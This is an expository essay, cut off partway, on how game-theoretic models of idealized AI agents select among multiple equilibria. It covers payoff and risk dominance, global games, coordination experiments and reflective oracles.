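# How idealized models of interacting AI agents decide which equilibrium is played

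## Why a model of several agents needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central prediction is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have several equilibria, and game theorists call whatever determines which one the players reach *equilibrium selection*. The problem is nearly as old as game theory, and it also arises in artificial intelligence research, where researchers model advanced systems as idealized agents that hold precise beliefs and never miscalculate. In a game with several equilibria, such a model makes no definite prediction until some part of it picks one. Often that part looks like a technicality, such as an oracle that all the agents consult, a prior probability over possible opponents, or a convention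 for breaking ties.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

A *game* consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and cannot make binding agreements. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a *pure strategy* is the special case in which the player picks one action with certainty. A *best response* is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. This rules out only gains from one player changing strategy alone, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and all the players might gain by changing together.

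In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomize do so independently. A *correlated equilibrium* drops that restriction. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) describes it using an impartial mediator, which may be a machine. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

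Both are *solution concepts*, formal rules that determine which outcomes of a game count as solutions. A solution concept may admit one outcome or thousands.

### The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes

In the *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A hunter who chooses Hare always gets 3. Stag is the best response to a partner who is certain to choose Stag (4 against 3), and Hare is the best response to one who is certain to choose Hare (3 against 0). It is therefore an equilibrium for both hunters to choose Stag, and also for both to choose Hare.

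In a third equilibrium, both hunters randomize. A hunter is willing to randomize only if both actions have the same expected payoff. When the partner chooses Stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* from Stag and 3 from Hare, so the two are equal at *p* = 3/4. If each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects a payoff of 3. No equilibrium has only one hunter randomizing, because a hunter whose partner's choice is certain has a single best response.

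Unlike the hunters, the players in the *battle of the sexes* prefer different equilibria. Payoffs are (2,1) if both choose A, (1,2) if both choose B, and (0,0) otherwise. Both A and both B are equilibria, since a player who deviates alone gets 0. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the second player chooses A with probability *q*, the first player expects 2*q* from A and 1 − *q* from B, which are equal at *q* = 1/3. By the same calculation, the second player is indifferent when the first chooses A with probability 2/3. Each player therefore chooses their preferred action with probability 2/3, so they match with probability 4/9 and each expects a payoff of 2/3. That is less than the 1 each would get in the equilibrium the other prefers.

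| Game | Equilibrium | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | both Stag | 4, 4 |
| Stag hunt | both Hare | 3, 3 |
| Stag hunt | each Stag with probability 3/4 | 3, 3 |
| Battle of the sexes | both A | 2, 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | both B | 1, 2 |
| Battle of the sexes | each own favourite with probability 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

The two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium in these games fit a general pattern. Van Damme reports that almost all games have an odd number of equilibria, and that a game with *k* pure equilibria almost always has at least *k* − 1 mixed ones.

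A mediator can improve on the mixed equilibrium in the battle of the sexes. If it tosses a fair coin and recommends A to both players on heads and B to both on tails, neither player gains by disobeying, and each has an expected payoff of 3/2. But a coin with any other bias works too, so allowing correlated equilibria increases the number of candidate outcomes from three to infinitely many, and someone still has to choose the bias.

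### What "the agents play a Nash equilibrium" leaves open

Suppose two perfectly rational agents play the battle of the sexes, and each does its part in the Nash equilibrium it likes best. The first plays A and the second plays B, so they get (0,0), the worst result in the game. Each action is part of an equilibrium, but the two together are not one, because each agent chooses only its own action. The same failure can occur in the stag hunt, where the agents' interests don't conflict. An agent that aims for the equilibrium where both play Stag gets 0 if its partner aims for the one where both play Hare.

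Van Damme recounts one of the original arguments for Nash equilibrium, which Nash made in 1950. Nash reasoned that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to use it, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. A prediction that meets these demands has to be an equilibrium. But the argument assumes uniqueness, which the definition of equilibrium does not guarantee. Van Damme notes that the argument works only if the theory selects a single equilibrium in every game.

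Games with several equilibria are also common in practice. *General Social Agents* (2025), a study of AI and human participants in symmetric two-player games, needed one equilibrium prediction per game as a benchmark. Even counting only symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy, just 467 of 1,487 games had a unique equilibrium, and one game had 10,051. For the other 1,020 games, the researchers adapted a selection procedure that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) states that with several equilibria "the theory alone does not predict which will occur", and adds a measure of how much each equilibrium stands out.

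An economist describing human behaviour can sometimes leave open which equilibrium is played. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, argued on the podcast AXRP that the designer of an artificial agent cannot, because the designer eventually has to choose a learning scheme, and that scheme will lead to some outcome. People who approach each other on a pavement can rely on conventions that have survived a long history of such meetings. Oesterheld finds it harder to guess what AI systems will do when they meet for the first time without having trained against each other.

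### Existence, convergence and selection

Results about equilibrium can concern whether a game has an equilibrium (existence), whether the agents reach one (convergence), or which one they reach (selection). These questions are logically separate, and most theorems are about existence or convergence.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. A second proof, in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash 1951), shows more clearly what this result leaves undecided. It uses a continuous map that turns any set of strategies, one for each player, into another. The map raises the probability of every action that would beat the player's current expected payoff, in proportion to the improvement, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Brouwer's theorem ensures that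 such a map has a *fixed point*, a set of strategies that the map leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, no player can improve by switching actions, so the strategies form an equilibrium. In the stag hunt the map has three fixed points, and Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees only that at least one exists, does not rank them.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves a convergence result for agents that play the same game repeatedly, learn to predict how play will continue, and eventually respond almost optimally to their predictions. Along almost every course of play, the agents' behavior eventually stays close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Which equilibrium that is may depend on the course play has taken and on the round.

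Kang also analyses a simpler procedure, in which each agent predicts the other's next move and best-responds to it, and proves that such agents end up in an equilibrium of the single round if their predictions become accurate. In the stag hunt, the theorem allows either equilibrium. Two agents that expect Hare will play Hare, see their predictions confirmed, and go on playing Hare for ever, and the same is true of Stag.

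Kang's proof supports the claim about stability, but a reader could take it to show more. Kang counts only the failure to approach a Nash equilibrium as a "game-theoretic failure", so agents that settle on Hare and forgo a quarter of the available payoff have not failed in this sense. The theorem shows that the behaviour of AI agents in a market will settle down, but it would take a further argument to show whether they will compete or keep prices high. Oesterheld makes the general point in the AXRP interview that training agents to respond well to their surroundings can still leave them in a bad equilibrium, since everyone in such an equilibrium is already responding perfectly.

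A proof that an equilibrium exists, or that agents converge to one, is easily mistaken for an account of which equilibrium they play. Phrases like "converges to equilibrium" suggest that there is only one. When a proof constructs an equilibrium, readers can easily remember that example as the prediction. And in models of idealized agents, the same assumption often helps establish that an equilibrium exists and also selects one. For instance, a model may include a shared oracle so that agents can reason about one another without an infinite regress, but the oracle's definite answers also determine what the agents do.

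### Where selection makes no difference

A game with only one equilibrium needs no rule for choosing one. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Oesterheld points out that repeating the game or adding a way to enforce promises can make cooperation an equilibrium too, so that there are several to choose from.

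The other safe case is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game may have many equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs, and they are *interchangeable*: if each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is again an equilibrium. A short argument proves both facts. Write *u* for the first player's expected payoff, which the second player wants to make small, and let (*s*, *t*) and (*s′*, *t′*) be equilibria. Then

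*u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *t′*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t′*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t*).

The first and third steps hold because *s* and *s′* are best responses for the first player, and the second and fourth hold because *t′* and *t* are best responses for the second. The chain ends where it began, so all its terms equal the same number, which is called the *value* of the game. Therefore *s* does as well against *t′* as *s′* does, and *t′* does as well against *s* as *t* does, so (*s*, *t′*) is an equilibrium.

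This is why the builders of programs for chess, Go or two-player poker hardly had to worry about choosing an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, show what changes with more players using the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one on their own will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore designed Pluribus to beat strong human players rather than to satisfy a particular solution concept.

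A zero-sum game with three players can still need a rule for choosing an equilibrium. Suppose we add a third player to the battle of the sexes who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The game is now zero-sum, but the original two players face the same problem as before. A rule can also be needed when every player gets the same payoff in each of the equilibria to be chosen between. In an example from Nash's 1951 paper, two players get 1 each if they choose the same one of two actions and lose 10 each if they choose different ones. Neither cares which action they match on, but they both lose if each plays their part of a different equilibrium.

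Nash called a game *solvable* if its equilibria are interchangeable, and classed games like the battle of the sexes as unsolvable. Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, argue that players can work out their acceptable choices by reasoning alone only if a game is solvable. They consider two players using pure strategies. A choice is acceptable to a player only if it is a best response to every choice the player thinks the other might make, and the other player reasons in the same way. If the equilibria are interchangeable, one largest pair of sets of choices meets this condition, and both players can deduce it from the payoffs. The battle of the sexes has two such pairs, one in which both players choose A and one in which both choose B, and nothing in the payoffs or the logic favours either.

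### Selection rules and the replacement test

Hu and Kaneko resolve the unsolvable case by adding to both players' beliefs an "identifier", a particular equilibrium that their predictions must include. It might come from a feature of the game, such as one equilibrium being better for everyone, or from past experience that makes one equilibrium stand out. The identifier is an example of a *selection rule*, which is whatever in a model determines which equilibrium the agents play, whether or not it is called that. Some selection rules are explicit, such as payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is best for all, and risk dominance, which favours the one that is safer under uncertainty. Others follow from an assumption made for a different purpose.

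Assuming symmetry can determine which equilibrium is played. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries, and it seems natural to require that identical agents in identical positions behave alike. In the stag hunt this requirement excludes nothing, since all three equilibria treat the hunters alike. The battle of the sexes stays the same if the players trade places and A and B trade names. Only the mixed equilibrium also stays the same under this exchange, so requiring symmetry selects it, even though it is the worst equilibrium for both players.

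One can test whether a conclusion depends on equilibrium selection by replacing the model's equilibrium with another that meets the same definitions and checking whether the conclusion changes. "Rational agents hunt the stag" fails this test, because both hunters choosing Hare is also an equilibrium. "Each hunter expects at least 3" passes, because a hunter can secure 3 alone by choosing Hare, and in any game no equilibrium gives a player less than the player could secure alone. In the battle of the sexes, the corresponding guarantee is an expected payoff of 2/3, which the first player gets, whatever the other does, by choosing A with probability 1/3. "The agents avoid (0,0)" fails the test, because it holds in both pure equilibria but not in the mixed one, where the outcome is (0,0) with probability 5/9.

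A conclusion that holds in some equilibria but not others may still be true, but it then depends on the selection rule as well as on the agents' rationality, so the rule needs its own defence. The problem is less serious when the conclusion fails only in a mixed equilibrium. Van Damme reviews the objection that a player in such an equilibrium has no positive reason to randomize, since every action in the mixture gives the same expected payoff. The problem is more serious when the conclusion changes between both hunters choosing Stag and both choosing Hare, because in either equilibrium each hunter would do worse by switching alone.

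## Classical criteria: payoff dominance, risk dominance and small uncertainty

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, is the best-known attempt at a general selection rule. Their theory selects exactly one equilibrium in every finite game.

### One solution for every game

Van Damme traces the theory to three requirements. The theory must recommend a single strategy to each player, no player may gain by departing from the recommendation, and the theory must apply to a game wherever that game arises. The last requirement is the strongest, because it makes the solution depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the players' history or the names of the actions. A symmetric game must therefore have a symmetric solution, which in the battle of the sexes is the mixed equilibrium.

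Suppose the first player can take a payoff of 3/2 and leave before the battle of the sexes begins. If this player stays, the second might reason that the first can get more than 3/2 only if both choose A, and so choose A too. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out this inference. Once the first player stays, the remaining game is still the battle of the sexes, so its solution is still the mixed equilibrium, worth 2/3. The first player should therefore leave, and if the first player stays, the second must conclude that this was a mistake. Van Damme discusses a game of this kind and regards both ways of reasoning as coherent, but finds no way to combine them.

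To solve a game, the theorist first adds a tiny probability that each player picks any given action by mistake, then splits the game into independent parts and deletes inferior actions. The theorist compares the remaining candidate equilibria in pairs, first by payoff dominance and then by risk dominance. If neither criterion settles the choice, the theorist uses a method that Harsanyi and Selten call the tracing procedure.

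The theory is a convenient benchmark because it always produces a definite answer, and *General Social Agents* uses it as one. Of the equilibria selected by the paper's version of the theory, 59 per cent were in pure strategies. The paper acknowledges that no criterion for choosing the best equilibrium has universal support.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player prefers it to every other equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both hunters to choose Stag, which gives each a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The battle of the sexes has no payoff-dominant equilibrium because one player prefers A and the other prefers B.

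Risk dominance compares how much confidence each equilibrium requires. A hunter should choose Stag only if the partner is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same, whereas choosing Hare requires only a 25 per cent chance that the partner chooses Hare. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, Stag has an average payoff of 2 and Hare has 3, so the equilibrium in which both hunters choose Hare is risk-dominant.

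When a two-player, two-action game is not symmetric, Harsanyi and Selten multiply what each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the stag hunt, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for Stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for Hare. In the battle of the sexes, the products are tied at 2 × 1 = 2 when both choose A and 1 × 2 = 2 when both choose B. A small change in payoffs would break this tie. If the first player got 2.1 instead of 2 when both choose A, risk dominance would pick A, and the solution would change from the mixed equilibrium, which gives the second player 2/3, to one that gives the second player 1.

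The payoff-dominant equilibrium can also change when the players' incentives stay the same. Suppose each hunter gets a bonus of 2 whenever their partner chooses Hare. Neither hunter can influence their own bonus, so each still needs to be 75 per cent sure that the partner will choose Stag before choosing it too, and Hare stays risk dominant. But both choosing Hare now pays 5 each, against 4 for both choosing Stag, so payoff dominance switches from Stag to Hare. One of the axioms from which Harsanyi and Selten derive risk dominance in two-by-two games requires games with the same best responses to have the same risk-dominant equilibrium. Payoff dominance violates this axiom, which makes it hard to defend as a principle of individual choice.

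### The tracing procedure

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through a model of how players form expectations. In the stag hunt, the model starts with hunters who know that the solution is either for both to choose Stag or for both to choose Hare, but don't know which.

Each hunter assumes that the partner already knows the solution, and assigns probability *z* to that solution being Stag. The hunter plans to choose Stag if *z* is above 3/4. Nobody else knows this hunter's *z*, so Harsanyi and Selten have the others treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The others' prior is therefore that the hunter will choose Stag with probability 1/4.

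Each hunter then adjusts their plan in response to a partner who follows the prior with weight 1 − *t* and the partner's own current plan with weight *t*. At *t* = 0 only the prior counts, so Stag has an expected payoff of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and Hare has a payoff of 3, and both hunters plan to choose Hare. As *t* rises to 1, each hunter gives less weight to the prior and more to the other's current plan. Since both already plan Hare, neither has a reason to change, and the procedure ends with both choosing Hare.

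Other priors can lead to a different equilibrium. Suppose the first hunter starts out 90 per cent confident that the partner will choose Stag, and the second only 50 per cent confident. The first plans Stag (an expected payoff of 3.6, against 3 for Hare) and the second plans Hare (2 for Stag, against 3). As *t* rises, the first hunter's expected payoff from Stag falls as 3.6(1 − *t*) and reaches 3 at *t* = 1/6. The second hunter's expected payoff from Stag rises as 2 + 2*t* and would reach 3 only at *t* = 1/2. The first hunter therefore switches to Hare before the second would switch to Stag, and both end up choosing Hare. If the second hunter had started out 72 per cent confident, that hunter would have switched to Stag at about *t* = 0.11, before the first switched to Hare, and both would have ended up choosing Stag.

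If each player in the battle of the sexes starts by thinking the other is equally likely to choose A or B, the first plans A and the second plans B. Both want to switch at *t* = 1/3, so there is no unique path to follow. Harsanyi and Selten add a small logarithmic penalty on strategies that give some action a probability near zero. This makes the path unique, and by symmetry it leads to the mixed equilibrium.

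The tracing procedure thus converts a prior into an equilibrium, and in the stag hunt the assumption that all values of *z* are equally likely determines which one. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) object that this way of choosing a prior is somewhat ad hoc, but it is still used. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses the evaluation of language models as a game and finds 128 equilibria. To compare their riskiness, it also starts from a uniform prior over which equilibrium each player will aim for, then revises that prior according to expected payoffs.

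### Harsanyi's change of mind

The two criteria conflict in the stag hunt. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects Stag. They assumed that rational players could rely on one another's collective rationality. Van Damme finds their arguments less than convincing, and reports that they conceded in a postscript that players can't be expected to follow payoff dominance unless it is part of their idea of rationality from the beginning.

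Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, makes the point with a game where the answer seems obvious. Two players each choose High or Low, and get 6 each if both choose High, 3 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. High is a best response only for a player who expects the other to choose High, and the same is true of the other player, so the reasoning is circular. Colman also rejects the idea that each player should treat the other's actions as equally likely. That would make High the better choice, but each player could then predict that the other will certainly choose High, which contradicts the assumption. By the same argument, rational players could not keep the uniform prior in risk dominance as a belief. Harsanyi and Selten can reply that the tracing procedure exists to replace that prior.

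The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking need not help players agree on the better equilibrium. In his version of the stag hunt, each player gets 9 if both choose Stag and 7 if both choose Hare. If only one chooses Stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to choose Hare still gains from persuading the partner to choose Stag (8 instead of 7). Players would therefore propose Stag whatever they intended, and the proposal would convey no information. The argument is weaker in the stag hunt used here, since Hare pays 3 whatever the partner does and a hunter who intends to choose it gains nothing by lying.

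Harsanyi said that reflecting on Aumann's arguments had led him to use risk dominance alone (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and takes the most probable equilibrium as the solution.

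### Why refinements leave both equilibria standing

Another approach is to strengthen the definition of equilibrium so that fewer outcomes qualify. Game theorists call the resulting concepts *refinements*. The best known is Selten's *trembling-hand perfection*, which requires an equilibrium to be robust to rare mistakes. It uses modified versions of the game in which every player must play each action with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of some sequence of equilibria of these modified games as the minimum probabilities go to zero.

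This can eliminate equilibria that rest on indifference. Suppose two players each choose Up or Down. They get 1 each if both choose Up and 2 each if both choose Down. If they choose differently, the one who chose Up gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both choosing Down is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to Up still gets 2. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose Up by mistake, Up is strictly better. The only perfect equilibrium is therefore the one where both choose Up, although it gives each player less.

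In the stag hunt, the same test eliminates none of the equilibria. If the partner means to choose Stag but makes a mistake with probability *e*, Stag has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *e*), which exceeds Hare's 3 as long as *e* is below 1/4. If the partner means to choose Hare, Stag's expected payoff is only 4*e*, so Hare is better as long as *e* is below 3/4. Both pure equilibria are *strict*, meaning that a player who deviates alone does strictly worse, and van Damme and Carlsson observe that strict equilibria pass every established refinement test. The mixed equilibrium is perfect too, since it already gives both actions positive probability. The Hare equilibrium does tolerate a higher probability of mistakes than the Stag equilibrium, which matters when mistakes recur in a population of players who keep adapting.

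### Global games: when the safe payoff is uncertain

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derive risk dominance from a more basic assumption, which makes it look less arbitrary. In a *global game*, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a little noise. For two players with two actions each, van Damme and Carlsson prove that as the noise vanishes, repeatedly eliminating strategies that are certain to do worse than another leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

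In the stag hunt, for example, suppose Hare gives an unknown payoff of *x*, with every value from −1 to 5 equally likely in advance, while Stag still gives 4 if both hunters choose it and 0 otherwise. Each hunter sees *x* plus a small error of their own, say at most 0.01 in either direction.

1. A hunter who sees more than 4 chooses Hare, because Stag can never pay more than 4. A hunter who sees less than 0 chooses Stag.
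2. Now consider a hunter who sees exactly 4. The partner's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, and a partner with a higher signal chooses Hare. Stag therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2 and is worth at most 2. Hare is worth 4, so it is strictly better at 4, and also at signals slightly below 4.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so the range in which they choose Hare now starts a little lower. The argument applies again at the new boundary, where Stag is still worth at most 2, and it keeps lowering the boundary until Hare too is worth only 2.
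4. The same reasoning works upwards from 0. At the upper boundary of the range in which both are known to choose Stag, the partner chooses Stag with probability at least 1/2. Stag is worth at least 2, so this boundary rises until it also reaches 2.

The hunters therefore choose Stag if they see less than 2 and Hare if they see more. When the safe payoff is 3, both choose Hare, even though each is almost certain that *x* is close to 3 and that Stag would be better for both. The size of the errors doesn't affect the cutoff, only how many rounds of reasoning are needed to reach it. The two signals can differ by at most 0.02, so each round of elimination moves a boundary by at most 0.02, and getting from 4 down to 3 takes at least 50 rounds.

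With more than two players, the agreement between global games and risk dominance breaks down. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson compare four selection rules, two of them due to the economist Werner Güth, one with Bernd Kalkofen. If Stag pays 4 only when all the hunters choose it, the rules select Stag when the safe payoff is below these cutoffs:

| Selection rule | Two hunters | Three hunters | What a hunter assumes about the other two |
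|---|---|---|---|
| Güth's deviation stability | 2 | 2 | they act as one |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 2 | 1.53 | each independently follows the prior |
| Global game | 2 | 1.33 | zero, one or two choosing Stag are equally likely |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance | 2 | 1 | each independently chooses Stag with probability 1/2 |

With three hunters and a safe payoff of 1.4, two of the rules select Stag and two select Hare. Van Damme and Carlsson attribute the differences to what the rules assume about the correlation between the other players' beliefs or strategies. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner study games with more actions, in which higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the rest. They prove that the global-game method still selects a single outcome as the noise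 vanishes, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the noise.

### Other small perturbations select other outcomes

In a global game, the hunters are uncertain about a payoff they share. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider uncertainty that is independent for each hunter. Suppose each hunter has a small chance *e* of finding a hare worth more than 4, and otherwise finds one worth 3. A hunter with an ordinary hare who expects the partner to hunt the stag unless the partner finds a better hare gets 4(1 − *e*) from Stag, which beats 3 if *e* is below 1/4. The Stag equilibrium then survives, as does the Hare equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the choice between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the situation being modelled.

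Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) make a more general objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, who are themselves choosing best responses to some beliefs, and so on. Both Stag and Hare are rationalizable in the stag hunt. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that whenever a player has several rationalizable actions, a small change in the player's beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action.

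Such a change could select Stag at a safe payoff of 3 through a long chain of beliefs. Each hunter is sure that the safe payoff is 3, sure that the partner is sure of it, and so on for a hundred levels, but the next level contains an imagined hunter who believes that Hare pays less than 0. That hunter must choose Stag. A hunter who is certain of facing such a partner must also choose Stag, since 4 exceeds 3, and the same reasoning applies at each level back to the real hunters. If the chain ended instead in a belief that Hare pays more than 4, both real hunters would choose Hare. In practice, nobody could distinguish either set of beliefs from common knowledge that the safe payoff is 3.

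Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only robust predictions are those that hold for all rationalizable strategies, which game theorists could have made without any refinement. "Each hunter expects at least 3" is such a prediction, but "both choose Hare" is not. Their *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* extends the result to repeated games, where small changes in beliefs can single out any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure alone, even if the players remain certain about the payoffs of the repeated game.

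Penta (2013) replies that the 2007 theorem's test is too demanding in many settings, because it drops all common knowledge about payoffs. If it is common knowledge in the stag hunt that the safe payoff lies between 1 and 3.5, no chain of beliefs can end with a hunter for whom one action is always better. But the global-game argument also needs such hunters, since it starts from signals above 4 and below 0. Assuming these bounds therefore rules out both Weinstein and Yildiz's perturbations and the derivation of risk dominance, and both equilibria are possible again. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, instead question the assumption about the players' reasoning. A hunter who suspects that the partner can't follow a chain of a hundred beliefs has little reason to act on it.

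### Do people follow payoff dominance?

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested this with a *minimum-effort game*, which extends the stag hunt to more players and more actions. Each member of a group chooses an effort level. A player's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with the player's own effort, as on a production line where the slowest worker sets the pace. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium with the highest effort. The subjects played repeatedly, and Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that they were uncertain only about each other's choices. According to Charness's summary, small fixed groups converged to the payoff-dominant equilibrium,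 while large groups failed to coordinate on it.

A made-up example shows why group size could matter so much. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and gets twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. Everyone gets 7 if all choose 7 and 1 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 gets −5. Starting from a common level, a player who raises their effort by one gains 1 if everyone else does the same and loses 1 otherwise, so raising it is worthwhile only if the probability that all the others do so is above 1/2. A single partner who is 90 per cent likely to raise their effort meets this condition, but fourteen such partners, acting independently, all do so with a probability of only 23 per cent. Payoff dominance predicts the highest effort in both cases, so the failure of large groups to reach it is evidence against payoff dominance as a description of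 human behaviour. The success of small groups is weaker evidence in its favour, because people who keep meeting the same partners can also learn to trust them.

Experiments with two players give similar results unless the players can communicate. Charness had students play three stag hunts with payoffs like Aumann's, for ten periods each and with changing partners. Without messages, they chose Stag in 40, 35 and 29 per cent of decisions, the lowest figure coming from the game where hunting alone was most costly. Over the three games, Stag's share fell from 55–60 per cent in the first two periods to 35–40 per cent in the last two. When one player could first send a written statement of intent, both chose Stag 86 per cent of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, most senders announced that they would cooperate but few did, so the senders in the stag hunts were not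 simply keeping their word. Messages had much less effect when senders had to choose their action before writing.

Charness also reports an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, in which the safe action always paid the same, as Hare does here. In the second half of the session, pairs reached the better equilibrium 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent with messages from one player and 90 per cent with messages from both. Harsanyi and Selten's theory can't explain this difference, whichever criterion it puts first, because the game that follows a message has the same payoffs as the game without one and must therefore have the same solution under the theory.

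## Reflective oracles: how a shared oracle fixes the equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten give their players a theory of what the others will do. Two computer programs that can read each other's source code can't replace this theory by each simulating the other, because each simulation would contain another one and neither program would ever halt.

Better methods of prediction do not remove the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first predicts that and chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads. Starting from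 tails leads to the same contradiction. The economist Ken Binmore made the point in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it does not also take part in the game. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program ever stops, doesn't help either, because it does not cover programs that use the oracle.

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting both players randomize, but it treats players as special objects and lists them separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that are ordinary programs in a world made of programs, so they put the randomness into an oracle that all the programs share. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's.

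### What a reflective oracle answers

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. Each query consists of a program *M* that outputs 0 or 1 and a rational number *p*, and asks, roughly, whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle *O* is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If *M*, running with access to *O*, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 with certainty.
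- If *M*, running with access to *O*, outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or randomize between them in any proportion. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query, so the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query describes it completely.

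This freedom to randomize lets a reflective oracle avoid the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered 0. If *x* is below 1/2, it should always have answered 1. Only *x* = 1/2 is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this program's question with 1 half the time.

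Now suppose the program outputs the answer it receives. The online post *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* uses this program to show that the definition can allow several possibilities. The program outputs 1 with probability *x*, and the conditions hold exactly when *x* is 0, 1/2 or 1. The definition does not rank these three possibilities, even though they arise from a single query about a single program, without any game.

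### Why reflective oracles exist

To show that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues start from an arbitrary guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. They define which guesses count as corrections of this one. In a corrected guess, the answer to each query must be true according to the original guess, but any answer is allowed when the probability equals *p*. Each program's output probability must also be updated by one step of computation, averaging over coin flips and oracle answers. A guess that is one of its own corrections is a fixed point and describes a reflective oracle.

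Without the allowance for ties, there might be no fixed point, because the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as a program's probability of outputting 1 rises past *p*. Allowing every intermediate answer at exactly *p* fills the gap. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a fixed point exists but, like Brouwer's theorem in Nash's proof, does not identify which one.

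The proof also gives a stronger result. One can fix the oracle's answers to some queries arbitrarily and still find answers to the rest that meet the two conditions for those queries.

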